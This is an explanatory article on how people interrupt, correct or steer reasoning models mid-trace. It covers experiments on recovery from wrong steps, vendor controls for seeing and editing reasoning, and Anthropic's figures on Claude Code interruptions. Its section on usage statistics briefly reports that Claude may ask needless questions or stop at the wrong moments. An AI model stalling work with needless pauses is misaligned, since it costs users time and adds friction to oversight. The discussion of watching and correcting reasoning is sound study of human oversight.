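# Interrupting a reasoning model when its visible reasoning goes wrong

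## What it means to interrupt a model while it reasons

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long working text before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are well-known early examples. The working text is called the reasoning trace, or trace, and it can include calculations, plans, abandoned attempts and checks. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that traces for difficult mathematics questions regularly run to 128,000 tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for such working. Some products show the raw trace and others show only a summary.

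Because the trace comes before the answer, a person reading along may notice a mistake while the model is still writing. They can then stop the model, point out the mistake and let it continue. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2026) gives this case as one reason to study interruption. According to the paper, the usual alternative is to abort the run, edit the text by hand and start from scratch, which discards any good work in the trace. The wait can be substantial, since OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS took more than six minutes on average on the paper's coding problems. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) also suggests that a stronger model could correct a weaker model's mistake in the middle of a derivation, or that a human overseer could steer the reasoning away from something unsafe without shutting it down.

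### One token at a time

A language model produces text by repeating a single operation. It takes in everything written so far, computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token and adds it to the end. If $q$ is the question and $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_T$ are the tokens of the trace, then each token is a draw

$$r_t \sim M(\cdot \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{t-1}),$$

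where $M$ is the model and the bar means "given". *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a proposal for steering models by changing their traces, divides the process into a reasoning stage and a response stage. A special marker closes the trace, and the model then writes its response, again token by token, given the question and the whole trace. The final answer is the result that the response states.

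The prefix is the part of the trace written so far. Everything the model writes next depends on it, and the formula is the same whether the model or someone else wrote those words, which is what makes interruption possible. Because sampling is random, the same prefix can lead to different endings on different runs. The chance of success from a prefix is the share of those endings that are right, which researchers estimate by sampling many continuations.

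As an example of a mistake, suppose a model is asked how many integers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and the model might carelessly add them to get 53. But 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 are multiples of both, so the sum counts them twice. The right answer is 53 − 6 = 47.

Ordinary generation only adds text, so once "33 + 20 = 53" is in the prefix, the model can build on it or retract it but cannot delete it. If the model retracts the line, the mistake and the later retraction both stay in the prefix.

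How strongly a mistaken line affects what follows seems to depend on the setting. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a study of long tasks spread over many turns, reports that models make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors, and that larger models are just as susceptible. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were an exception, and their accuracy at the hundredth turn held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Taken alone, this would suggest that reasoning models no longer have the problem.

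Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found otherwise on harder problems. They put complete failed solutions in the prompt and told the model to verify them before solving the problem afresh. With one wrong draft present, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% on ten competition problems, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.75%. On an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions can be compared by structure, new attempts resembled the wrong draft more closely than attempts made without it did. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports losses even when researchers pick the wrong answers in the context at random, so the errors need not be ones the model would have made itself. Plausibly, a model can redo a routine step but may imitate a failed plan for a hard problem. However, none of these experiments isolates a single bad line in a running trace, and a whole draft in the prompt gives the model more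 wrong reasoning to follow than a line such as "33 + 20 = 53".

### A wrong step is not a wrong answer

A wrong step is a false statement or an invalid inference in the trace, while a wrong answer is an incorrect final result. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the correct answer is 47, for example, a trace may reach 47, express doubt about it and end at 53, or it may contain a mistake and still end at 47.

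When a model reaches the right final answer after a wrong step, without outside help, that is recovery. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, tried to measure how common it is. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models and had another model, GPT-4o, mark the failures in each. Their Recovery Rate is the share of right answers among the traces with at least one marked failure:

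$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{at least one failure}).$$

On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it was 40.8% for models with reasoning training and 17.8% for comparable models without it. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, it was lower for the models with reasoning training, at 11.1% compared with 24.5%.

These figures show that a model can reach a correct answer despite a visible failure in its reasoning. They are less reliable as a measure of self-repair, because the list of failures includes the "lucky guess", which Nyandwi and colleagues define as a correct answer with wrong reasoning. Any trace marked as a lucky guess therefore counts as a recovery by definition. Skipped steps also count as failures, even when the trace contains no false statements. GPT-4o saw the correct answer while marking the traces, which may have influenced its judgement of the reasoning.

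In the counting problem, a model can reach the right answer by luck and appear to have corrected itself. Suppose it miscounts the multiples of 5 as 14, also forgets the overlap, and adds 33 + 14 = 47. The answer is right because the two mistakes cancel, but the model has corrected neither. Bachmann and colleagues describe traces in which the right answer appears at the very end with no relevant justification before it, sometimes with an explicit statement that it is a guess. One can tell such a case from a real retraction only by reading the trace.

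Recognizing a mistake is also a different task from recovering from it. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) test the two separately in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* For the first, they show a model a piece of reasoning and ask whether it is any good. For the second, they put the same piece inside the model's own trace, leave the trace open, and let the model continue. In one example, a polynomial's value at 8 is 3/56, but the inserted reasoning arrives at 1/9 and ends with a statement that the calculation is trustworthy. A model might well reject that passage when asked about it, yet continue from it when it appears in its own trace.

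### Stopping partway and going on

Wu and colleagues give interruption a compact notation. Without interruption, the model takes the question and produces a trace and an answer: $M(q) \mapsto (r, a)$. With interruption there are two stages:

$$(1)\quad M(q) \mapsto r_{:X} \qquad\qquad (2)\quad M(q, r_{:X}, i) \mapsto (r'_{X:}, a').$$

In stage 1, the model writes a fraction $X$ of its trace, the prefix $r_{:X}$. If the full trace would have had 1,000 tokens and $X$ is 0.3, the prefix is the first 300 tokens. Someone then adds the text $i$. In stage 2, the model continues from the question, the prefix and the added text. It writes the rest of the trace, $r'_{X:}$, and an answer, $a'$, which may differ from the answer $a$ it would have given without the added text.

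The fraction $X$ can be set only in an experiment, because it depends on the length of the finished trace. The researchers let the model finish, then cut the trace at 10%, 30% and so on up to 90%, and restart the model from the cut. A person watching live cannot know whether the model is a third of the way through or nearly done.

What goes into $i$ decides the kind of interruption:

- A hard interruption demands an answer now. The added text is the marker that closes the trace, so $r'_{X:}$ is empty; a stricter version also opens the answer in a fixed format, which leaves room for little but the result. After "33 + 20 = 53", the likely answer is 53.
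- A soft interruption asks for speed, with a line such as "Please answer faster". The model may go on reasoning, but it might now skip the check that would have revealed the overlap.
- An update adds information. If the user writes that the range should run to 200, the right answer becomes 66 + 40 − 13 = 93.

A correction is an interruption that points out or replaces a wrong step. Like an update, it adds information, but it leaves the right answer unchanged, whereas Wu and colleagues call an update necessary when it changes the right answer. In their experiments, the prefix could be sound reasoning about a problem whose conditions then changed. When a correction is needed, the prefix itself contains the error. The accuracy losses of up to 60% that they report for late updates are therefore not failure rates for corrections.

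The new text can go inside the open trace, as though the model had written it, or in a new message from the user. Wu and colleagues mostly put it in the trace, partly because some models cannot properly close their reasoning, read a message and then resume.

Trace editing deletes or rewrites part of the prefix, so it can remove a mistake that adding text would leave in place. The intervention function in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* allows both methods, since at any point it either does nothing or returns a new sequence that replaces the partial trace. An editor could replace "33 + 20 = 53" with "33 + 20 − 6 = 47", and the model would continue from a prefix with no sign of the error. The paper's main experiments only inserted a reminder at the start of the trace. Both methods need access to the trace while the model is writing it, which many commercial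 interfaces do not provide, so most of the controlled evidence comes from open-weight models.

### Four endings to one count

Suppose the prefix ends with "33 + 20 = 53" and nobody intervenes. The model may carry the number through and answer 53. Or it may begin the next line with "Wait", notice that 15 is on both lists, subtract the six shared multiples and answer 47. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) identify short expressions of doubt like this one as central to how models recover. The same model can produce either ending from the same prefix because of random sampling alone.

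Suppose a reader stops the model and adds, "You have counted the multiples of 15 twice." The model may subtract 6 and answer 47. It may also dispute the correction, ignore it, or accept it and subtract the wrong number, so a true correction does not guarantee a right answer.

The last possibility is a restart, which in the notation is $M(q)$ again. This discards the whole trace, including the wrong line. The new trace starts without the mistake but also without a warning about it, so the model may well add 33 and 20 again. If the user restarts with a note about double counting, the prompt has changed, and any improvement could come from the note or from the fresh start.

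Restarting loses almost no work on a problem this short, and it may even be the better choice. In one version of their experiment, Cheng and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the draft was wrong and warned them not to copy it. On most of the tasks, the models were still much less accurate than they were with no draft. Restarting is less attractive when a long trace contains hours of sound work and one bad line, because the model then has to redo all of that work.

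### Would it have recovered anyway, and what did the help supply?

Three of the four endings can produce 47, so final answers alone are not enough to distinguish them. Measuring a correction's effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without it. The natural comparison is to continue the same prefix many times without the correction. If 70 of 100 uncorrected runs reach 47 and 90 of 100 corrected runs do, the correction has added 20 percentage points, though someone who saw only the corrected runs might credit it with all 90. Restarts give a further baseline, since a correction that does worse than starting again is a poor use of the reader's attention.

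If the help did make the difference, what the model's success shows depends on how much the help revealed. A reader might write "check your work", "some numbers appear twice", "subtract 6", or simply the answer, "47". A model that solves the problem after "check your work" evidently had what it needed and had not used it, while one that answers correctly after "47" has shown only that it can copy.

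Evaluators of AI systems call this the problem of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, retries or help to get a model to show an ability it already has. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the aim as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model scores in a given test and what it could score with better elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a claim about what a model can do is really a claim about a test configuration if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the ability.

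The gap has no fixed limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines elicitation by the effort a motivated bad actor would plausibly make, and acknowledges that there will always be further ways to improve a model's performance. The phrase "unlocking or enhancing" is similarly imprecise, because enhancing an ability may mean supplying part of it.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers a more practical test. Its 2024 example protocol has its evaluators read the transcripts of failed runs to find out why they failed, and ask whether another team could rapidly and predictably raise the score. Its guidelines from the same year separate "spurious" bottlenecks, which are easy to fix and do not reflect a real limit, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. If a model forgets an overlap but corrects the mistake when told "check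 your work", the bottleneck looks spurious. If it still cannot identify which numbers it counted twice, the bottleneck is more likely to be real.

Li and Goyal built two tests that closely fit these two questions. To test recoverability, they take problems that the model can solve alone, disturb its trace with misleading text and check whether it still finds the answer. Guidability is the ability to build on correct partial reasoning that someone else supplies. To test it, they take problems that the model solves at most once in eight attempts and give it the opening part of a stronger model's trace. Some models appeared quite guidable on coding problems, scoring up to 47.3%, but the researchers then found that most of the guidance already contained the answers.

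## Reports and records of use: how people watch a model and step in

The interruptions described so far took place in experiments, where researchers chose in advance where to cut the trace and could read and change all of it. People using a commercial product can usually see only what the company displays. They decide for themselves when something has gone wrong, and they can step in only through the controls the product offers.

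In *Thinking details interruption*, an undated post on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes using ChatGPT Pro to rewrite a white paper. Two minutes in, the model made a bad assumption, and the user "watched as the entire process slowly went awry". The user asked OpenAI for a way to delete a bad assumption, or to interrupt the model's thinking and redirect it. The post probably predates November 2025, when users gained a button for interrupting long runs, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

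A user of the code editor Cursor made a similar request in *Intervening with agent in mid-work*, an undated thread on the Cursor forum. The user had seen an agent (a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or editing files) start to write things that made no sense, and wanted to redirect it without reverting completely to the previous stage. Replies suggest sending a new command, which can help but feels like "chasing" the agent, and propose a pause button.

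These posts are better evidence that people want to step in than that stepping in works, because neither describes a successful correction or reports a run's final output.

### What a reader looks for

A bad assumption is only one sign of trouble. In the earlier problem of counting the integers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, a reader might notice any of these:

- A misread question. The model counts the numbers divisible by 3 *and* 5, which gives 6.
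- An unsupported assumption. The model decides that the range leaves out 100, finds 19 multiples of 5 instead of 20, and is on course for 46.
- A loop. The model lists the multiples of 3, doubts the list, and makes it again several times over.
- An abandoned good idea. The model proposes to subtract the shared multiples, then drops the plan without giving a reason.

A loop or a dropped plan may not contain any false statements, so a reader who checks each line for truth could miss both. Anyone who has the question can catch a misreading, and a loop is visible from its repetition, but a reader can recognize a dropped plan as a mistake only by knowing that it would have worked. The user studies address how well people spot these problems.

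Even when the model's reasoning is sound, it may need to change because the user remembers a requirement they left out of the question.

### Five ways to respond

A reader who notices a problem can wait, add a message, edit the trace, branch from an earlier point, or restart with a better prompt. In practice, these options differ in what the model's context contains when it writes the next token.

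| Response | What the model continues from | The wrong line |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The prefix as it stands | Stays, even if the model retracts it |
| Add a message | The prefix and the message | Stays, with the correction after it |
| Edit the trace | A rewritten prefix | Goes |
| Branch | The prefix up to an earlier point | Goes, with everything after that point |
| Restart | The new prompt | Goes, with the whole trace |

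Much of the written advice concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads a user's files, runs commands and makes changes while the user watches. *Guiding the Conversation Mid-Task*, an unsigned and undated engineering guide, suggests that users press Escape if the direction is wrong, type a one-sentence correction and let the agent resume. If only the tactics are imperfect, it suggests letting the agent finish and reviewing the changes at the end. It recommends scrapping the session after three corrections and starting again with a sharper prompt.

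Anthropic's own, less patient advice for Claude Code is to correct the agent as soon as it goes off track, and to restart after two failed corrections of the same problem, because by then failed approaches clutter the context. The choice of two corrections rather than three looks arbitrary. The company claims that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always" does better than a long one full of corrections. It gives no measurements, but the claim fits what Cheng and colleagues found when they left failed drafts in a model's prompt.

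The two guides disagree more seriously about whether to wait before correcting a mistake. Correcting early saves time if the model would have carried the mistake through to the end. If the model was about to retract it anyway, the reader has wasted effort and possibly disturbed a run that was going well. Neither guide explains how to tell these cases apart, and it's hard to see how a person watching a single run could.

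Claude Code also supports a form of branching. Anthropic explains that every user prompt creates a checkpoint, and that the product keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints. Pressing Escape twice opens a menu for restoring the conversation, the code, or both. Because the checkpoints are tied to prompts, the user can return to the point before a request but not to a chosen line in the reasoning that followed it. The snapshots cover only changes that Claude made with its file-editing tools. If Claude deleted a file with a shell command, rewinding can remove that step from the conversation but doesn't restore the file.

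### What the reader gets to see

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine controls the software that samples each token, so they can display the full reasoning trace as it grows, stop it at any line, change the text and feed the edited text back to the model.

The large closed products show much less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for Claude's reasoning, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary written by a different model or receive an empty field, which is the default on Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models. Anthropic says it summarizes partly to prevent misuse. Several of these recent models may also refuse requests to set out their internal reasoning in the answer.

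Google likewise returns "thought summaries" of the raw thoughts of its Gemini models. If the developer streams the response, so that text arrives while the model is still generating, the summaries arrive in instalments and a reader can use them to follow the run live. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, one of the company's programming interfaces returns an encrypted record of the reasoning with each step of thought, but the readable summary may be empty.

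Summaries tend to hide more when the trace is longer. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, Claude finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the summary gives three divisions and the result, 21, so a reader could check every step. A summary of a 128,000-token trace couldn't be that complete and still be readable. Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but a slip like "33 + 20 = 53" isn't a key idea and may be left out. A summary might also reduce ten rounds of a loop to a single sentence, or omit an idea that appeared briefly in the trace and was dropped. Because another model writes the summary, it may also contain new errors, and the reader may end up correcting a mistake that the reasoning model never made.

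Some products now generate text for the person watching. Several recent Claude models can write a progress update before they use a tool, describing what they have just found and what they are about to do. In Anthropic's example, the agent has found that a login program never renews an expired token and is about to edit the file responsible. Someone who knows the program could well object at that point. But here too, the developer receives a summary of the update. The models also write fewer updates at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool use, probably the runs where a watcher would most want them.

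With GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a plan of the model's thinking upfront, so that they could adjust its course while it worked. A plan is a good place to catch a misread question, since the misreading is likely to shape all of it, but it can't reveal mistakes the model makes later, such as an arithmetic slip.

Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, and GPT-6 Pro has been able to split a task among several agents working in parallel. A user may now first notice a bad assumption in a half-finished answer, or may have to choose which agent to watch.

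### What the reader may change

Closed products mostly don't let developers remove a wrong line of reasoning, even when they can see it. Each block of thinking that Claude returns carries a signature, which is an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When a conversation continues after a tool call, the developer's software sends the block back, and Anthropic's server decrypts the signature to recover what the model originally wrote, so rewriting the readable part has no effect. The server also ignores any new text a developer puts in an empty thinking field. Anthropic requires developers to return the thinking blocks in the latest message unedited and in the same order.

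Seven recent Claude models also check the text that came before each thinking block. If the developer's software alters the instructions, the list of tools or an earlier message, the thinking that follows no longer matches its history and the request can fail. So a developer who wanted to replace "33 + 20 = 53" with "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" could not edit that line, and changing the question that led to it could make the request fail.

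Developers could once get partly around such limits by prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reply so that the model continues as though it had written them. Claude 4.6 and later models reject a prefilled reply with an error, whether or not thinking is on. Earlier models reject it while thinking is on, so developers can't use it to correct a reasoning run.

Google also asks developers to return its encrypted signatures unchanged. When an answer is disappointing, Google advises them to study the thought summary to see how the model broke down the task, and to use that to steer the model towards the right result. In practice, this would mean writing a better prompt or sending a follow-up message.

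Developers can still add text where they can't edit the model's reasoning. For example, if a Claude response reaches its length limit, the developer can send the unfinished turn back unchanged, add a new user message, and have the model continue. But users of these closed models can't use a remedy that was tested by rewriting an open-weight model's trace.

### Getting a message in while the model works

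On 5 November 2025, OpenAI added a way for ChatGPT users to interrupt long-running queries, such as deep research or GPT-5 Pro queries. The user clicks "Update" in the sidebar and sends a message, and the model is supposed to adjust without restarting or losing progress. OpenAI's example is someone researching bookshelves who remembers that the wall is 72 inches wide and that they can't drill into it.

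This is an update, not a correction, because the reasoning was sound until the facts changed. TechRadar's *You can now interrupt ChatGPT as it learns to take feedback* describes a similar case in which an analyst realizes halfway through a report that a source is out of date and asks for 2024 data instead of 2022 data. Nothing in either description suggests that users can't send corrections the same way. The ChatGPT Pro user with the white paper could have used the button to redirect the model, though not to delete the assumption. OpenAI published no figures on how often the model adjusts properly.

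OpenAI has since built similar controls into other products. In February 2026, deep research began letting users edit the research plan before a run and adjust the run's direction partway through. ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, lets users follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions while it works.

TechRadar describes the model as adjusting immediately. The developer documentation for GPT-6 sets out a slower process, at least for software that calls the model directly. OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* explains how a program can send a user's message while a response is running:

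1. The program asks for a response, say a project plan for a task-tracking app, and receives an identifier for it.
2. While the model is working, the user adds a requirement. In OpenAI's example, the project must be small enough for one developer to finish in two weeks. The program sends this with the identifier.
3. The server accepts the message, which means only that it has joined a queue. The model has not yet acted on it.
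4. The server finishes the current output item, along with any work by OpenAI's own tools that is already under way.
5. The first response ends, with a label recording that steering cut it short, and the server starts a new response that includes the message.

If the first response finishes before the message takes effect, that response counts as complete and a second one can still follow. If the model is waiting for the program to supply a tool result or an approval, the message waits too. If the connection drops, the program can't assume a queued message is still queued.

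Steering does not change output the program has already received, undo earlier actions or cancel tools that have started. An agent that has emailed the wrong customer can learn of the mistake through steering, but the email has already been sent. A mistaken "53" also stays in the output, and the correction has to overcome its influence.

The fourth step also delays the correction. If a long stretch of reasoning counts as a single output item, a reader who spots the double counting near the beginning has to wait for the model to finish the stretch before the message arrives, and by then the model may have built a good deal on the wrong number. Finding out where in a run a message helps most is a task for the correction experiments. The feature works only with the GPT-6 family.

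### How often people interrupt Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the best figures on how people use such controls. It reports how often users interrupted Claude Code, measured by the turn, which begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People who had used it for around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

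Experienced users interrupt Claude more often, but they also seem to trust it more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action before it happens and so rarely need to stop Claude midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, particularly as the default settings require approval for each action. A beginner who refuses a proposed command has supervised Claude without adding to the 5% interruption rate. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would call for more interruptions however they supervise it.

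Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with the other trend because the count is per session instead of per turn and the people are different. No single figure therefore describes how often experienced people step in.

People often have little time to read anything during a turn, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In runs of that length, a person could plausibly watch an early mistake spread.

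To find out why work stopped, the researchers had Claude analyse 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group the reasons. The most common were:

| Why people interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
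| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To change requirements partway | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The largest category of human interruptions, at 32%, combines updates that supply missing context with corrections, and the table does not show how many were corrections. If the same share held among experienced users, about 3% of their turns would end in an interruption of this combined kind, and some of those would correct faulty reasoning. Loops may account for some of the 17% who found Claude slow or excessive. The people who had enough help, or who wanted to do the next step themselves, may have had no complaint about the work.

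Claude paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but concedes that Claude may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The listed reasons for pausing concern choices, information and permission. They don't include finding a mistake in its own reasoning, so the pauses are weak evidence about how Claude recovers from such mistakes.

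People using Claude Code interrupt it because of its reasoning, but also because of a file that should not have changed, a failing test, or a long silence. A user may press Escape without having read any of the model's thinking. The figures do not separate these cases from interruptions caused by a wrong step in the trace, so they do not measure faulty reasoning either.

We also don't know how the stopped runs would have ended, because the study did not continue any of them without the user's message. Some would presumably have failed, but in others Claude might have noticed the problem a few lines later. The 9% therefore doesn't measure how often Claude goes wrong or how often people prevent a failure by stepping in.

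### Whether experts are better at rescue

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined the outcomes of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. "Verified success" also required firm evidence, such as passing tests or committed code.

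In sessions with errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user, novices reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also gave up more often. In 19% of their troubled sessions, the attempt failed with no code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The researchers compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separated users in software occupations from the rest, so differences in the tasks experts chose don't fully explain the gap.

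The link between expertise and recovery does not establish that experts know when to step in and what to say, because part of that link is built into the measure. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so someone who caught and fixed an error could earn a higher rating for doing so. Claude also considered how precisely the user framed their directions, and precise directions may help a troubled session recover without any interruption. Anthropic did not report separately on sessions in which the user stopped Claude partway.

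In the same study, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as done, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Claude typically took around ten actions after a prompt before the user wrote again. In ordinary use, then, people seem to leave most of the individual steps to the model. A mistake like adding 33 and 20 without subtracting the overlap occurs in those steps, which people supervise least.

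## Sampling studies: what a partial trace says about the answer

Whether to correct a mistake immediately or wait depends on what the model would do without the correction. A person watching a single run never learns this, but researchers with an open-weight model can estimate it by sampling many continuations of the same partial trace.

### The chance of success from a prefix

Write $V(p)$ for the chance of success from a prefix $p$ under fixed sampling settings. If $N$ continuations produce $k$ right answers, the estimate is

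$$\hat V(p) = \frac{k}{N}.$$

Bachmann and colleagues call this quantity the potential and usually use 128 continuations for each estimate. When the prefix is empty, $V$ is the model's success rate from scratch.

Single steps can raise or lower $V$, but under the model's own sampling the rises and falls balance:

$$V(p) = \sum_s M(s \mid q, p)\, V(p + s).$$

Here $s$ is a possible next step, $M(s \mid q, p)$ is the probability that the model writes it, and $p + s$ is the prefix with that step added. Every continuation from $p$ begins with some next step, so the success rate from $p$ is the average of the success rates after each possible step, weighted by that step's probability.

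Here is an example from the counting problem, with invented percentages. The model has found 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and $V$ is 60%. Half the time, the model next subtracts the six shared multiples, and $V$ rises to 95%. The other half of the time it writes "33 + 20 = 53", and $V$ falls to 25%. The average of these two values is 60%, which is what $V$ was before the model wrote the line.

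In 200 such runs, 100 would take each line, and 95 + 25 = 120 would end right. The average $V$ after the line is 80% among those 120 runs and 29% among the 80 that end wrong. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, in general, the average $V$ of successful runs never falls from one token to the next. They conclude that every token should raise the chance of success on average, but this holds only among successful runs. They also describe sharp falls in individual traces as going against the theorem, but a theorem about the average allows such falls. In the example, 25 of the 120 successful runs passed through the bad line.

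The balance means that waiting does not in itself improve a run's prospects, because $V$ already includes the chance that the model will catch its own mistake. The balance holds only for text that the model samples itself, so a person's correction can raise $V$ on average, and a planted error can lower it.

$V$ can stay high after a visible mistake. If the model nearly always rechecks its sums, $V$ after "33 + 20 = 53" might be 90% instead of 25%. In one trace that Bachmann and colleagues examine, Llama-3.1-8B overlooks that 17 is odd, but $V$ dips only slightly and the model later corrects itself. In another, Qwen2.5-7B tries a standard inequality between two kinds of average on a geometry problem about a box. The inequality is true, but its bound is too loose for this problem, and $V$ drops sharply. Someone checking whether each line is true would have flagged the slip about 17 but not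 the inequality.

### Tangents and insights

To see how often $V$ moves like this, Bachmann and colleagues sampled 128 traces for each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. They kept the traces with correct answers, from problems the model sometimes failed, and estimated $V$ at regular points along each one. They count an *insight* when $V$ rises by at least 40 percentage points from one point to the next, and a *tangent* when it falls by at least 30 points, whether suddenly or over several steps. A *late spike* means $V$ was still below 5% just before the end. A trace is *monotone* if no single step lowers $V$ by more than 10 points.

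| Model | Trained to reason | Insight | Tangent | Late spike | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No | 40% | 5% | 20% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 62% | 9.5% | 14% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 46% | 33% | 6% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 37% | 40% | 5% | 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 55% | 41% | 10% | 15% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 36% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The researchers say that tangents are more common in reasoning models, which tend to discard a correct answer and explore flawed alternatives. The AIME results support this only weakly, since Llama-3.1-70B, which has no reasoning training, went on tangents more than twice as often as Qwen3-32B. The pattern is clearer on the easier problems of MATH-500, where the two reasoning models had tangent rates of 35–40%, compared with 11–23% for the others.

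These figures are a reason not to interrupt at every setback. Stopping Qwen3-0.6B whenever its chance of success fell by 30 points would have interrupted 41% of the runs that eventually succeeded. However, a run whose $V$ has fallen to 30% will still fail 70% of the time, and the figures don't show that waiting is safe because the researchers dropped every run that ended with a wrong answer, including any that a tangent ruined.

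The insights suggest that much of a problem's difficulty often lies in one short stretch, so a hint that supplies the missing step could help a great deal. In a related experiment, Qwen3-0.6B solved many more problems when it started from the first 20% of a stronger model's trace. But the hard step isn't always where a person would expect it. One AIME problem concerns a woman who walks nine kilometres at different speeds and stops at a coffee shop for the same length of time each time. A small Qwen2.5 model set up the two equations and solved them for her speed, which barely raised $V$. Most of the rise came afterwards, when the model put the speed back into an equation to find the length of the stop.

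Bachmann and colleagues link late spikes almost entirely to the lucky guesses described earlier, so a high $V$ does not guarantee sound reasoning. On four-option multiple-choice questions, even a useless prefix should have a $V$ of about 25%.

The researchers also tried to construct traces without tangents. They sampled several candidates for the next piece of the trace, estimated $V$ after each, kept the best one and repeated the process. $V$ rose almost steadily along the resulting traces, so the model's own samples included better continuations. This method amounts to branching with perfect knowledge of which branch is most promising, and it takes far too much computation for ordinary use. Even measuring $V$ along one existing trace takes roughly a thousand times as many tokens as the trace contains.

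### Answering at once or carrying on

Researchers can examine a prefix with less compute by making the model answer from it immediately, as Wu and colleagues do in a hard interruption. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five open-weight models at every tenth of their length and forced a one-letter answer at each cut. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions in many subjects with up to ten options each.

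With no trace, the models got 31–42% of the GPQA Diamond questions right, and with the whole trace they got 49–73%. On MMLU-Pro, their accuracy rose from 40–50% to 61–79%. The steepest gains came after the first 60% of the trace, so stopping a run halfway would usually have lost most of the benefit.

Most of this effect came from the content of the trace. When the researchers replaced each trace with random tokens of the same length, accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the no-trace level. A trace from a different question usually lowered accuracy, by up to 18 points. The original tokens in scrambled order raised accuracy by at most 11 points, compared with 18–33 for the intact trace.

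The models also got 7–11% of the GPQA Diamond questions right with no trace but wrong after a full one. Many of these losses may be lucky guesses that the model later abandoned, since blind guessing gets a quarter of such questions right and the models scored only a little above that with no trace. The losses therefore don't necessarily show that someone should have stopped the model early.

A forced answer does not estimate $V$, because it leaves the model no time to catch a mistake. Answer formatting can also distort the measurement. Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped between 90% and 100% of the trace because the model often wrapped its answer in mathematical formatting, which pushed the forced choice towards option A.

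To test whether more time helps, Ballon and colleagues took prefixes from which one model gave a wrong answer and handed them to a second, usually stronger, model, which either answered at once or continued the reasoning first. On GPQA Diamond, the results ranged as follows across model pairs.

| Outcome for the second model | Cut at 20% of the trace | Cut at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Right, answering at once | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% |
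| Right, after continuing | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Same wrong answer, answering at once | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| Same wrong answer, after continuing | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |

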